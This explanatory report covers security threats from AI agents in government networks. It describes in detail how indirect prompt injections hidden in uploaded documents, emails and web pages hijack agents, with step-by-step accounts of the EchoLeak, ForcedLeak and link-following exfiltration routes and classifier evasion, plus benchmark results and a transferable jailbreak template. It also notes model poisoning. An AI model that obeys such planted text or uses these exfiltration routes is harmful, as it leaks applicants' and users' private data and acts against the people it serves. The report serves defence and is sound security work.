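# Security threats from AI agents inside government networks

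## What AI agents are and how they came into government networks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal someone has set. It acts through tools, which are functions the program can call, such as a database search, an email system or a way to run code. A language model on its own only produces text, but an agent turns some of that text into actions on other computer systems, often with nobody checking each step. Government agencies now run or are building agents for casework, cyber defense and military planning. The security problem starts with the access an agent needs to be useful, because anyone who can steer its next action can reach the same records and systems.

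### The loop, and a benefits agent to show it

Suppose a federal benefits office receives thousands of applications a month, and many arrive with a document missing. The office sets up an agent to find the gaps and write to the applicants. This benefits agent is invented, but each part of it is ordinary. Its goal for one run might be to check whether application 4471 is complete and to write to the applicant if anything is missing. The run then goes like this:

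1. The software around the model assembles the context window, which is all the text the model has before it when it decides what to do next. At the start the window holds the office's standing instructions, the goal and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case a lookup of the record for application 4471.
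3. The surrounding software reads that text and makes the actual call to the case system, using the agent's own account.
4. The case system returns the record, and the software adds it to the context window.
5. The model processes the whole window again, now longer, and chooses again. It might open the applicant's payslip, then the lease, then send a letter asking for a bank statement. When the model produces a closing summary and no further tool call, the run ends.

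Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle in its developer documentation. The model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats these steps until the task is complete.

The model in this loop never accesses the database directly. It produces a request, and the software supplies the credentials and carries the request out. A firm limit on what the agent can do therefore has to be set in that software or in the account's permissions, because the model may not follow a limit written only into its instructions. The context window matters just as much, because it holds the office's instructions together with the applicant's documents, and someone outside the office wrote some of that text.

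| | The benefits agent's set-up |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The office's standing instructions; the application form; documents that applicants upload (payslips, leases, bank statements, medical letters); case records; notes from earlier runs |
| Tools | Open an uploaded document; look up a case record; save a note to a case; send a letter by post or email |
| Permissions | Its own account, which can read every case record in the program and add notes to any of them; authority to send letters in the office's name to any address without a caseworker's approval; no power to approve a claim or change a payment |

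Wide read access is convenient because setting up one account for all cases takes an afternoon, and limiting an account to the record at hand takes much more engineering work.

A chatbot built on the same model could tell an applicant which documents the program requires, but it could not look up the case or send the letter. GAO's *AI Agents* (2025), a short briefing from the US Congress's audit office, gives a similar example from a shop's customer service, where a chatbot answers a question about an order and an agent works with other software to process the return. GAO also notes that there is no single agreed definition of an agent, and its own is broad enough to include self-driving cars.

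Ordinary automation also differs from agents in that a programmer fixes its sequence of actions in advance. Benefits offices, for example, have long had software that sends a standard letter when a field on a form is empty, and a tester can work through every branch of it. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so nobody can list all the possible sequences beforehand. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, sent a comment on agent security to the US standards institute NIST. The comment, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), treats this as the central difficulty because federal security frameworks assume deterministic software, which only executes predefined instructions.

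### How agencies adopted them

Three US administrations in a row have pushed agencies to use AI, and an annual public inventory lists some of the resulting uses. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a similar total for 2025 but covers 41 agencies and reports growth of 69 percent, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. Some of the growth probably comes from clearer reporting rules, as Brookings points out. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still in the pilot stage or earlier.

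Both totals cover every kind of AI, so neither gives the number of agents. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions for the inventory, also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It lets other agencies report common commercial uses collectively, including sorting email, handling help desk tickets and booking travel. An agent inside an office software package could easily be reported that way.

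The exemption leaves out the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War and has the most explicit plans for agents. In its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven priority projects. One of them, GenAI.mil, is to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. Enterprise Agents is to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents in office work, and Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support.

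Civilian agencies already use agents similar to the benefits agent. Larry Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope wrote in Nextgov's *3 priorities for federal CISOs in the agentic era*, a commentary for chief information security officers, that agencies are already embedding agents in benefits processing and case management, but he named no agency. Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's listed AI uses, about half, support services to the public and benefits processing, though the inventory does not show how many are agents.

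Government rules limit what such a system may do and where it may run. Applicants' incomes and diagnoses are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. If the model runs on a company's cloud, the office will look for approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses commercial cloud services against common security requirements so that agencies can reuse the result. The Defense Department rates cloud services on its own scale, where Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers its more sensitive unclassified information.

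The agent also needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a responsible official's formal decision that a system's security risk is acceptable and that it may run. OMB requires agencies to state in the inventory whether an AI use has an ATO. Federal networks are moving to zero trust, a security model that checks every request, wherever on the network it comes from. Zero trust suits agents better than perimeter security does, but checking identity does little to stop a properly identified agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

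### Three threats

Outsiders can take over an agency's own agent. Anyone can apply to the benefits office and hide instructions for the model in an uploaded document, a technique called indirect prompt injection. FDD stressed that the attacker needs no access to government systems, because an email or an outside document can carry the instructions. Agencies receive enormous numbers of public submissions and contractors' documents, and they would like agents to read them.

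Agency staff can also build agents that are unsafe from the start. The benefits agent, for example, has an account that can open every record in the program. Even without an attacker, one wrong lookup can put a stranger's medical details into a letter. Kovalsky wrote that teams often create and deploy agents in minutes, while security reviews run on monthly or quarterly cycles, and that some agents already operate inside government without the security team's knowledge. His employer sells security products and he gave no figures, so this is a practitioner's impression and doesn't show how widespread the problem is.

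Other people's agents can come in from outside. Some are attack agents, which intruders use to find and exploit weaknesses. On November 30, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about ready-made software that runs attack agents, which it calls "agentic offensive frameworks". CISA believes these frameworks use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as before, but make attacks faster and increase the number of victims, as Zurier reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026). An agent can also stray from a legitimate task. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents.

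A model may be corrupt before an agency receives it. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, lists this danger, called model poisoning, alongside hijacking and misbehavior. Mahmood cites an experiment in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters. A benefits office has no practical way to inspect a vendor's training data, so he directs his remedies for poisoning at model developers and the government's purchasing terms.

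### The five-country guidance

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario, so it is better evidence of the agencies' concerns than of actual incidents.

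Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. In the agencies' scenario, a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account took every step. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The benefits agent is vulnerable to the same trick because it reads text written by applicants who cannot log in to the case system themselves.

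Design and configuration risks come from errors in how builders put the system together. The agencies describe a customer support agent with a poorly vetted scheduling component and permissions that the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can keep using the earlier approval, and can also reach the agents that handle billing and refunds because nothing separates them from the support agent. Similarly, if the case system checked the benefits agent's authority only once each morning, an attacker who took over the agent at noon would still have the permissions approved that morning.

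The behavior group covers agents that act in ways their builders did not intend. For example, an agent meant to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. In the main scenario here, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. That looks at least as much like a failure of privilege, since the agent had permission to delete logs and nobody checked who was asking. The five groups overlap, and a single incident can belong to several.

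Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. The agencies describe a hypothetical system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. One agent then produces a false output, others accept it as true, and a malicious tool enters the system. Accountability risks arise from the difficulty of tracing errors to their cause. When several agents share a decision about a payment and the payment is wrong, the logs are fragmented and nobody can easily tell which component caused the error. Running the task again may not reveal the cause, because an agent can act differently on an identical prompt.

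All five groups concern agents that an organization deploys itself. They cover the threats from hijacking and careless building. Other documents, such as CISA's November alert, cover intruders' own agents.

The agencies' central recommendation is that organizations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", never grant them broad or unrestricted access, and expand their use in small steps. Organizations should also ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether they could simplify or abolish it. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want containment and reversibility to come before efficiency. The benefits agent does not meet this standard, because it handles medical letters and bank statements, and a mistaken letter can leave someone without a month's support. Yet Kovalsky describes benefits work as one of the uses already under way, so the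 agencies doing this work are either disregarding the advice or reading "low-risk" more broadly than the agencies that issued it.

### The case for moving fast

Four months before the guidance, Hegseth argued against caution in the January strategy. He told Pentagon leaders that military AI is a race in which "speed wins," and that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. He listed authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with testing and contracting rules. The strategy gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive requirements that are not in statute, and new models are to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him describing such barriers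 as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, so its comparison of the two is a judgment. That judgment is reasonable where an adversary is fielding the same technology and delay can lose a battle. It applies poorly to a benefits office, where a slower rollout means that letters take longer to send. The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, later co-wrote the guidance that puts containment ahead of efficiency.

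Mahmood's case for civilian use is easier to reconcile with the guidance. He argues that agents could speed up the administrative work that slows agencies down, but that legitimate security worries are holding back their use. He cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, which wrote that such worries "hinder adoption today". In his view, better security is the quickest route to wider use, and the government should supply it through standards, research and deployment guidance. FDD likewise presents its proposals as a way to sustain adoption, not slow it. Brookings' interviews with federal technologists also point to a cultural obstacle. Without clear backing from their superiors, even talented staff may fall back on safer, conventional methods.

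Despite their different tones, neither camp argues for keeping agents out of government or for running them without safeguards. They disagree about the order of safeguards and deployment. The five countries' agencies want evidence that an agent can be controlled before it gets access to anything sensitive. FDD wants oversight built alongside deployment, and Hegseth wants systems in use while the department learns from failures.

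The order of events matters because oversight requires staff. The guidance calls for human approval before any high-impact action, but Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026) that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Agencies were already behind on paperwork in the 2025 inventory, where Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed AI uses that agencies themselves rated high-impact lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk.

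## How outsiders take over an agency's agent through the text it reads

An indirect prompt injection can reach the benefits agent in a payslip, an email or a web page. If it works, the agent uses its own permissions to pursue the attacker's task, which is called agent hijacking.

### Why a language model has no firm boundary

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining it because both attacks arise from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose the benefits office's website has a box where people type a surname to look up a claim, and a careless programmer builds each command by pasting the typed text into a line of SQL. Someone who types SQL into the box can change the command, and the database may return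 every claim in the benefits program.

Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query, in which the website sends the database a fixed command containing an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling the slot, so it can only treat the slot's contents as a surname, whatever the person typed.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the analogy with SQL injection further. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research (the agency gives only the initial of his surname), wrote that many people with experience in web security see the resemblance and misunderstand the newer problem. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the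 next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. The office's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the applicant's payslip reach the model as a single run of tokens, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from acting on any part of that text.

One example is a recruitment system in which a model scores each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text instructing the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow that instruction just as it follows the recruiter's.

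Developers try to separate instructions from data by training models to give the operator's instructions priority, labeling outside text as data, and running detectors over incoming documents. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. A label is only more tokens, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow it. Filters that block known phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways. He advises organizations to assume that a risk of injection remains after every precaution, and to reconsider using a language model where the system cannot tolerate that risk.

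AI companies accept that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, although they have a commercial reason to dispute it. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Gavish (2026) wrote much the same for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

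A more hopeful claim came in August 2026. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his blog, relays Anthropic's report that an outside firm attacked its coding agent and that every attempt against three of its models failed. Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the result holds up, it doesn't refute David C's argument, because a test covers only the attacks it includes, while a parameterized query also stops attacks that nobody has invented yet.

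### An attack on the benefits agent

The attack relies on the benefits agent's wide read access and its ability to send letters without review. An attacker applies for benefits, gives an address they control, and uploads a payslip.

A payslip can look ordinary to a caseworker but contain text that a person would not notice. Willison describes two demonstrations of this from 2025. One hid white text on a white background in a PDF to steer the agent in Notion, a note-taking product, and the other put one-pixel type on a web page to steer Google's coding tool Antigravity. Software that extracts text from a file generally keeps the characters whatever their color or size, so the model receives the hidden text too.

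The run then goes like this:

1. The agent begins checking the application as usual.
2. It opens the payslip, and the surrounding software adds the whole text of the file to the context window, including the hidden part.
3. The model chooses its next action from the longer window. If the injection works, that action is a lookup of some other applicant's record. The case system receives a request from a valid account for a record that the account may read, and returns it.
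4. That record joins the window. The agent looks up another, and then more.
5. The agent writes to the attacker's address, as it would write to any applicant, but the letter contains other people's names, incomes and diagnoses.
6. The model produces a closing summary, which may record only that the agent checked the application and sent a letter.

The agent never exceeds its permissions. Like the purchasing agent in the five-country guidance, it has become a confused deputy. The attack may fail, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different days, but the attacker loses little if it does. The attacker can file again with new wording and wait for the reply by post.

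The benefits agent has no web browser, but data could also leave over the web through the notes it saves to cases. If the case system displays images in notes, a hijacked agent could save a note containing an image whose web address includes an applicant's details. When a caseworker opened the note, their computer would request the image from the attacker's server and send the details along with it. Researchers showed a similar attack against Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May 2026, according to Willison. That agent could email its own user without approval, and opening such an email loaded outside images, which could leak download links for the user's files.

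Hidden text could also serve aims other than theft, such as leading the agent to note that an incomplete application is complete. The agent cannot approve the claim, but a caseworker who trusts the note might approve it.

### The three conditions for stealing data

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make an agent vulnerable to data theft: it has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The benefits agent meets all three, and removing each would have a different drawback.

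| Condition | In the benefits agent | Effect of removing it | Cost to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | An account that can read every case record | Hidden text can still steer the agent, but it reaches only the attacker's own file | Engineering work to limit each run to one case; the agent can no longer compare cases |
| Exposure to untrusted text | Uploaded documents and whatever applicants write on the form | The attacker's instructions never enter the context window | Most of the agent's value, since reading documents is its job |
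| A way to send data out | Letters to any address; notes that load outside images | The agent may still collect other people's records, but they stay inside the office | Caseworkers must approve or send the letters themselves |

Willison thinks the ability to send data to outsiders is usually the easiest condition to remove, because an agent is often still useful without it. At the benefits office, restricting letters to the address on the application would not stop an attacker who wrote the application. The office would have to restrict the letters' contents, for instance by using a standard letter in which the agent can only tick the names of missing documents. Limiting each run to a single case record looks like the better remedy here, since the attacker would then receive only their own details.

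The routes by which data can leave are also easy to overlook. In September 2025, the company Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. As in the attack on the benefits office, the instructions came in through a public web form, this one for sales inquiries. When an employee later asked the AI about the inquiry, it collected other customers' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image. Salesforce had a list of sites from which its pages could load images, but one domain on the list had expired. The researchers registered that domain and received the data. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and then barred its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

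A case from July 2026 shows that an agent can leak personal data even when its web access is restricted. Anthropic allowed its Claude chatbot to open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. This stopped an attacker from having Claude build a new address containing stolen data. Ayush Paul got around the rule with a website whose pages linked to one another letter by letter. By following the links, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow links from fetched pages.

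Preventing an agent from sending data out does not stop attackers from hijacking it. OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests, but its help page warns that an injection in a file could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response. In the benefits office, an attacker who could no longer steal records could still make the agent save a false note to a case.

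### Why agencies are unusually exposed

Much of government has to accept documents from strangers, whereas a company can refuse their attachments or shut down a contact form that isn't worth the trouble. A benefits office, for example, must take applications from anyone who may be eligible, and it cannot reject a payslip because it doesn't know the sender. The danger depends on what the agent can access once it has read the text.

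An agent that handles records requests would be the most exposed. In the United States almost anyone, citizen or not, can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. To do its job, the agent would have to read the requester's letter, search internal files that include material the agency must withhold, and help prepare a reply to the requester. An agent on a tip line for fraud or crime would be nearly as exposed, since the line has to accept anonymous messages, often with attachments. If the agent checks tips against investigative files, it would be reading strangers' text while it has access to those files.

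An agent that only summarizes public comments on proposed rules gives an attacker little to steal, because most of the comments are already public. Hidden text in one comment could still make the agent distort its summary, perhaps by leaving out an objection that the agency is legally required to consider. Officials would probably not notice unless they read the comments themselves, and they use the agent to avoid that work.

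David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Inside a company, where colleagues write much of the text, the rule might restrict an agent very little. But the benefits agent would end up with the privileges of an applicant, who can see only one file and cannot write to anyone in the office's name. The rule is sound, and by its standard the usual set-up of such an agent is far from safe.

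Agencies' agents also read text that the public did not submit to them. The Australian Signals Directorate's five-country guidance gives the example of phishing emails containing malicious prompts that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. It notes that web search results can also bring injections into the context window. A foreign intelligence service has reasons to try this that an ordinary fraudster lacks. It may consider a list of people who receive disability payments, or who have reported a crime, worth a long effort even if nobody can sell it.

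### EchoLeak

The best-documented demonstration against a widely used office product is EchoLeak, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can access. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract some of that material by sending the employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak*.

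The email got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch prompt injections because the researchers worded it as ordinary business correspondence addressed to the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot's search could retrieve the email along with internal documents, putting the attacker's text in the same context window as the company's data.

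Copilot could not send email, so the data had to leave through its answer. The injected text led Copilot to add a link to the attacker's server, with the confidential details written into the address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of formatting them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which the employee's software would try to load automatically.

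The last defense was a list of approved sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. That service contacted the attacker's server and passed along the data. The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

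Reddy and Gujral call this a zero-click attack because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that brings the email into its search, but that requirement offers little protection to someone who uses Copilot every day.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on June 11. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the attack was possible against a major product with several defenses in place, but not that anyone lost data.

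Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system. But Willison lists similar earlier flaws in ChatGPT (April 2023), Google Bard (November 2023) and Slack (August 2024). The claim in Reddy and Gujral's subtitle, that EchoLeak was the first such exploit to need no click, is narrower and easier to defend.

The repair followed a pattern that Willison sees across the industry, in which vendors respond quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips that style of link and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from the material Copilot uses in some contexts. These changes leave the model as easy to manipulate as before, so the next attacker needs to find another way to get data out.

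A year later Varonis, another security company, found three more bugs in Copilot's enterprise search that together could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The Next Web reported that the attack, called SearchLeak, needed one click on a crafted link at a genuine microsoft.com address, which ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers need do nothing. Agencies that rely on a vendor's cloud product get such fixes without having to act, but they depend on the vendor to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before it was fixed.

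### AI browsers

An AI browser, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet, is a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types for its user. It meets all three conditions for theft as soon as its user logs in to anything. It can see whatever the user's accounts show, it reads pages and messages written by strangers, and it can open an address or submit a form anywhere on the web. A caseworker's browser might be logged in to email, a personnel system and the case system at the same time.

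OpenAI demonstrated this danger in December 2025 with a language model it had trained by trial and error to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model drafted an injection, tried it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revised it using a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. In one attack it found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the user's inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Blocking data leaks would not have prevented this, because no confidential data left the company.

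OpenAI used such attacks to retrain the agent but still recommends that people keep Atlas logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, check each confirmation request, and give the agent narrow instructions. An agency could make that advice policy, but much of the appeal of an AI browser is that people can give it broad tasks in accounts that are already open.

Six months after OpenAI's update, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into bypassing their safeguards and leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). There are warnings about government use in particular, but little evidence. In FedScoop's *Agencies face big risks in 2026 with AI browsers*, Elad Schulman, who runs a company that sells AI security, argues that these browsers endanger single sign-on sessions, in which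 one login opens many systems. He gives no example of an agency that was harmed.

### Who uses injection in practice

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. Evidence about real attackers is newer and much weaker. In April 2026 Google published a study of injections on the public web. Its analysts searched Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, for known injection patterns. They then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, many of which were articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that the genuine injections included pranks, attempts to influence search results, text meant to keep AI agents away, and some malicious attacks. A small number were meant to make an AI send out private data.

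Google's analysts saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The number of malicious prompt injections they found rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev, but that increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. The study covered only public web pages and excluded social media. Agencies are mainly exposed through private channels such as email and uploaded forms, which a web archive does not contain.

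Criminals appear to be interested in those channels. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents. In October the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

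There is little public evidence that states use injection against government agencies. Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the FDD comment to NIST, come closest to claiming that they do. They list backdoors, indirect prompt injection and data poisoning, and write that Russia, China and Iran "have already embraced some of these techniques" against ordinary language models. None of their examples is an injection by a state. For China they cite BRICKSTORM, malware that gave state hackers hidden access to business infrastructure and involved no language model. For Russia they cite the Pravda network, which spreads disinformation that AI models then absorb. Their sentence is defensible because they wrote "some", but a reader could easily think it covers all three techniques.

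One case from September 2026 does connect injection to a state's interests. According to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026), a group aligned with Russia put an injection into a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyze code. The group presumably hoped that a mention of nuclear weapons would make the model refuse to analyze the script. An agency's cyber defense agent could encounter such a script in its normal work and fail to report what the script does. That would be a success for the attacker, but a much smaller one than taking over the agent and using its permissions.

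The injection flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026 were also in commercial products, some of which agencies may use. There is no well-known public case of an outsider hijacking a government agency's own agent through the text it read. This is only weak reassurance, because agencies have little reason to publicize such an incident and many might not recognize one, since a hijacked agent's lookups and letters resemble its ordinary work. David C advises organizations to consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. A benefits office that kept only the case system's access log would see that its agent had opened forty records in a morning, but would have no copy of the payslip text that caused it to open them.

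## How often hijacking attempts succeed

Nearly everything known about how often injections work comes from tests in which researchers attack an agent in a simulated workplace. Results from the second half of 2026 range from one success in a thousand attempts to a hijack in 99 of 100 scenarios. Much of that spread comes from differences in the model, the attacker's skill and the number of tries, so a success rate is of little use to an agency without those details.

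### A simulated workplace

AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich, has four simulated settings: an office with email, calendar and file storage, a bank, a travel booking service, and the messaging service Slack. The paper that introduced it, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 legitimate tasks and 629 security test cases. By 2026 there were more than 900 pairings of a legitimate task with an attacker's task, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). One test case goes like this:

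1. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarizing the unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader.
2. The tester chooses an attacker's task, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server, and plants instructions for it where a stranger's text would naturally appear, for instance in the body of an email.
3. The agent starts work and comes across the planted text.
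4. When the run ends, a program inspects the simulated accounts. If the calendar went to the outside server, the hijack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote in its closing summary.

The attack success rate is the share of hijacking attempts that succeed. Testers usually also record how often the agent finishes the legitimate task, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect security score. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as if the user had asked for it, to find out whether the agent can do it at all. Otherwise, a model too weak to carry out a five-step theft would look well defended.

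A tester could build the same kind of test for the benefits agent. The agent's legitimate task would be to check application 4471, the tester would plant text in the payslip, and the program would search the outgoing letters for another applicant's details.

### From 11 percent to 81 percent

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published an experiment with AgentDojo. (The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, that summer, MeriTalk reported.) The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and at the time one of the best models at resisting hijacking. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time.

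The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tried them on the rest. The best one succeeded 81 percent of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, even though nobody had designed them for those settings. An attacker who had never seen the benefits office's case system could therefore practice on a different system that uses the same model.

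CAISI also examined five attacker tasks separately. They included sending a harmless email to a stranger, downloading and running a malicious program, and a long sequence in which the agent emails out the user's five largest files, deletes them and sends a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57 percent, but rates varied widely between tasks. Attackers often succeeded in getting the agent to run the malicious program, which is serious because it gives them a foothold for ordinary hacking. Stealing files succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it for that reason.

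These rates are now out of date. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by mid-2025 fixed attacks of the kind in AgentDojo had stopped working on the leading models. The jump from 11 to 81 percent is still the best short demonstration of why a low score on known attacks is weak evidence of security, because the model was the same in both tests and only the attacks had changed.

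### Thirteen models and 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a competition that the security company Gray Swan held with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent of the time. They hijacked every model at least once.

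In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing message in the inbox. To succeed, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Most scenarios likewise required the agent both to do the damage and to give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

Attackers succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5 percent of attempts. The rate for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 4.8 percent. Anthropic's three models had rates of 1.3 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5), 1.0 percent (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5 percent (Opus 4.5), and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also at the low end. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Models' general ability correlated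 only weakly with their resistance, and the correlation was not statistically significant. A model's family and training seemed to matter more.

Some of the competition's rules raised the measured success rates, and others lowered them. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off their additional filters. Real attackers rarely have these advantages, which is why Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. But they also counted a hijack as a failure if the agent's answer revealed it or if the participant never submitted the attempt for judging. A hijack that is revealed can still do harm, since a benefits office could lose forty records even if its letter log showed the loss afterward.

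After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how the models follow instructions. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agency uses would do better to develop attacks against the most resistant model available.

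### Rates in late 2026

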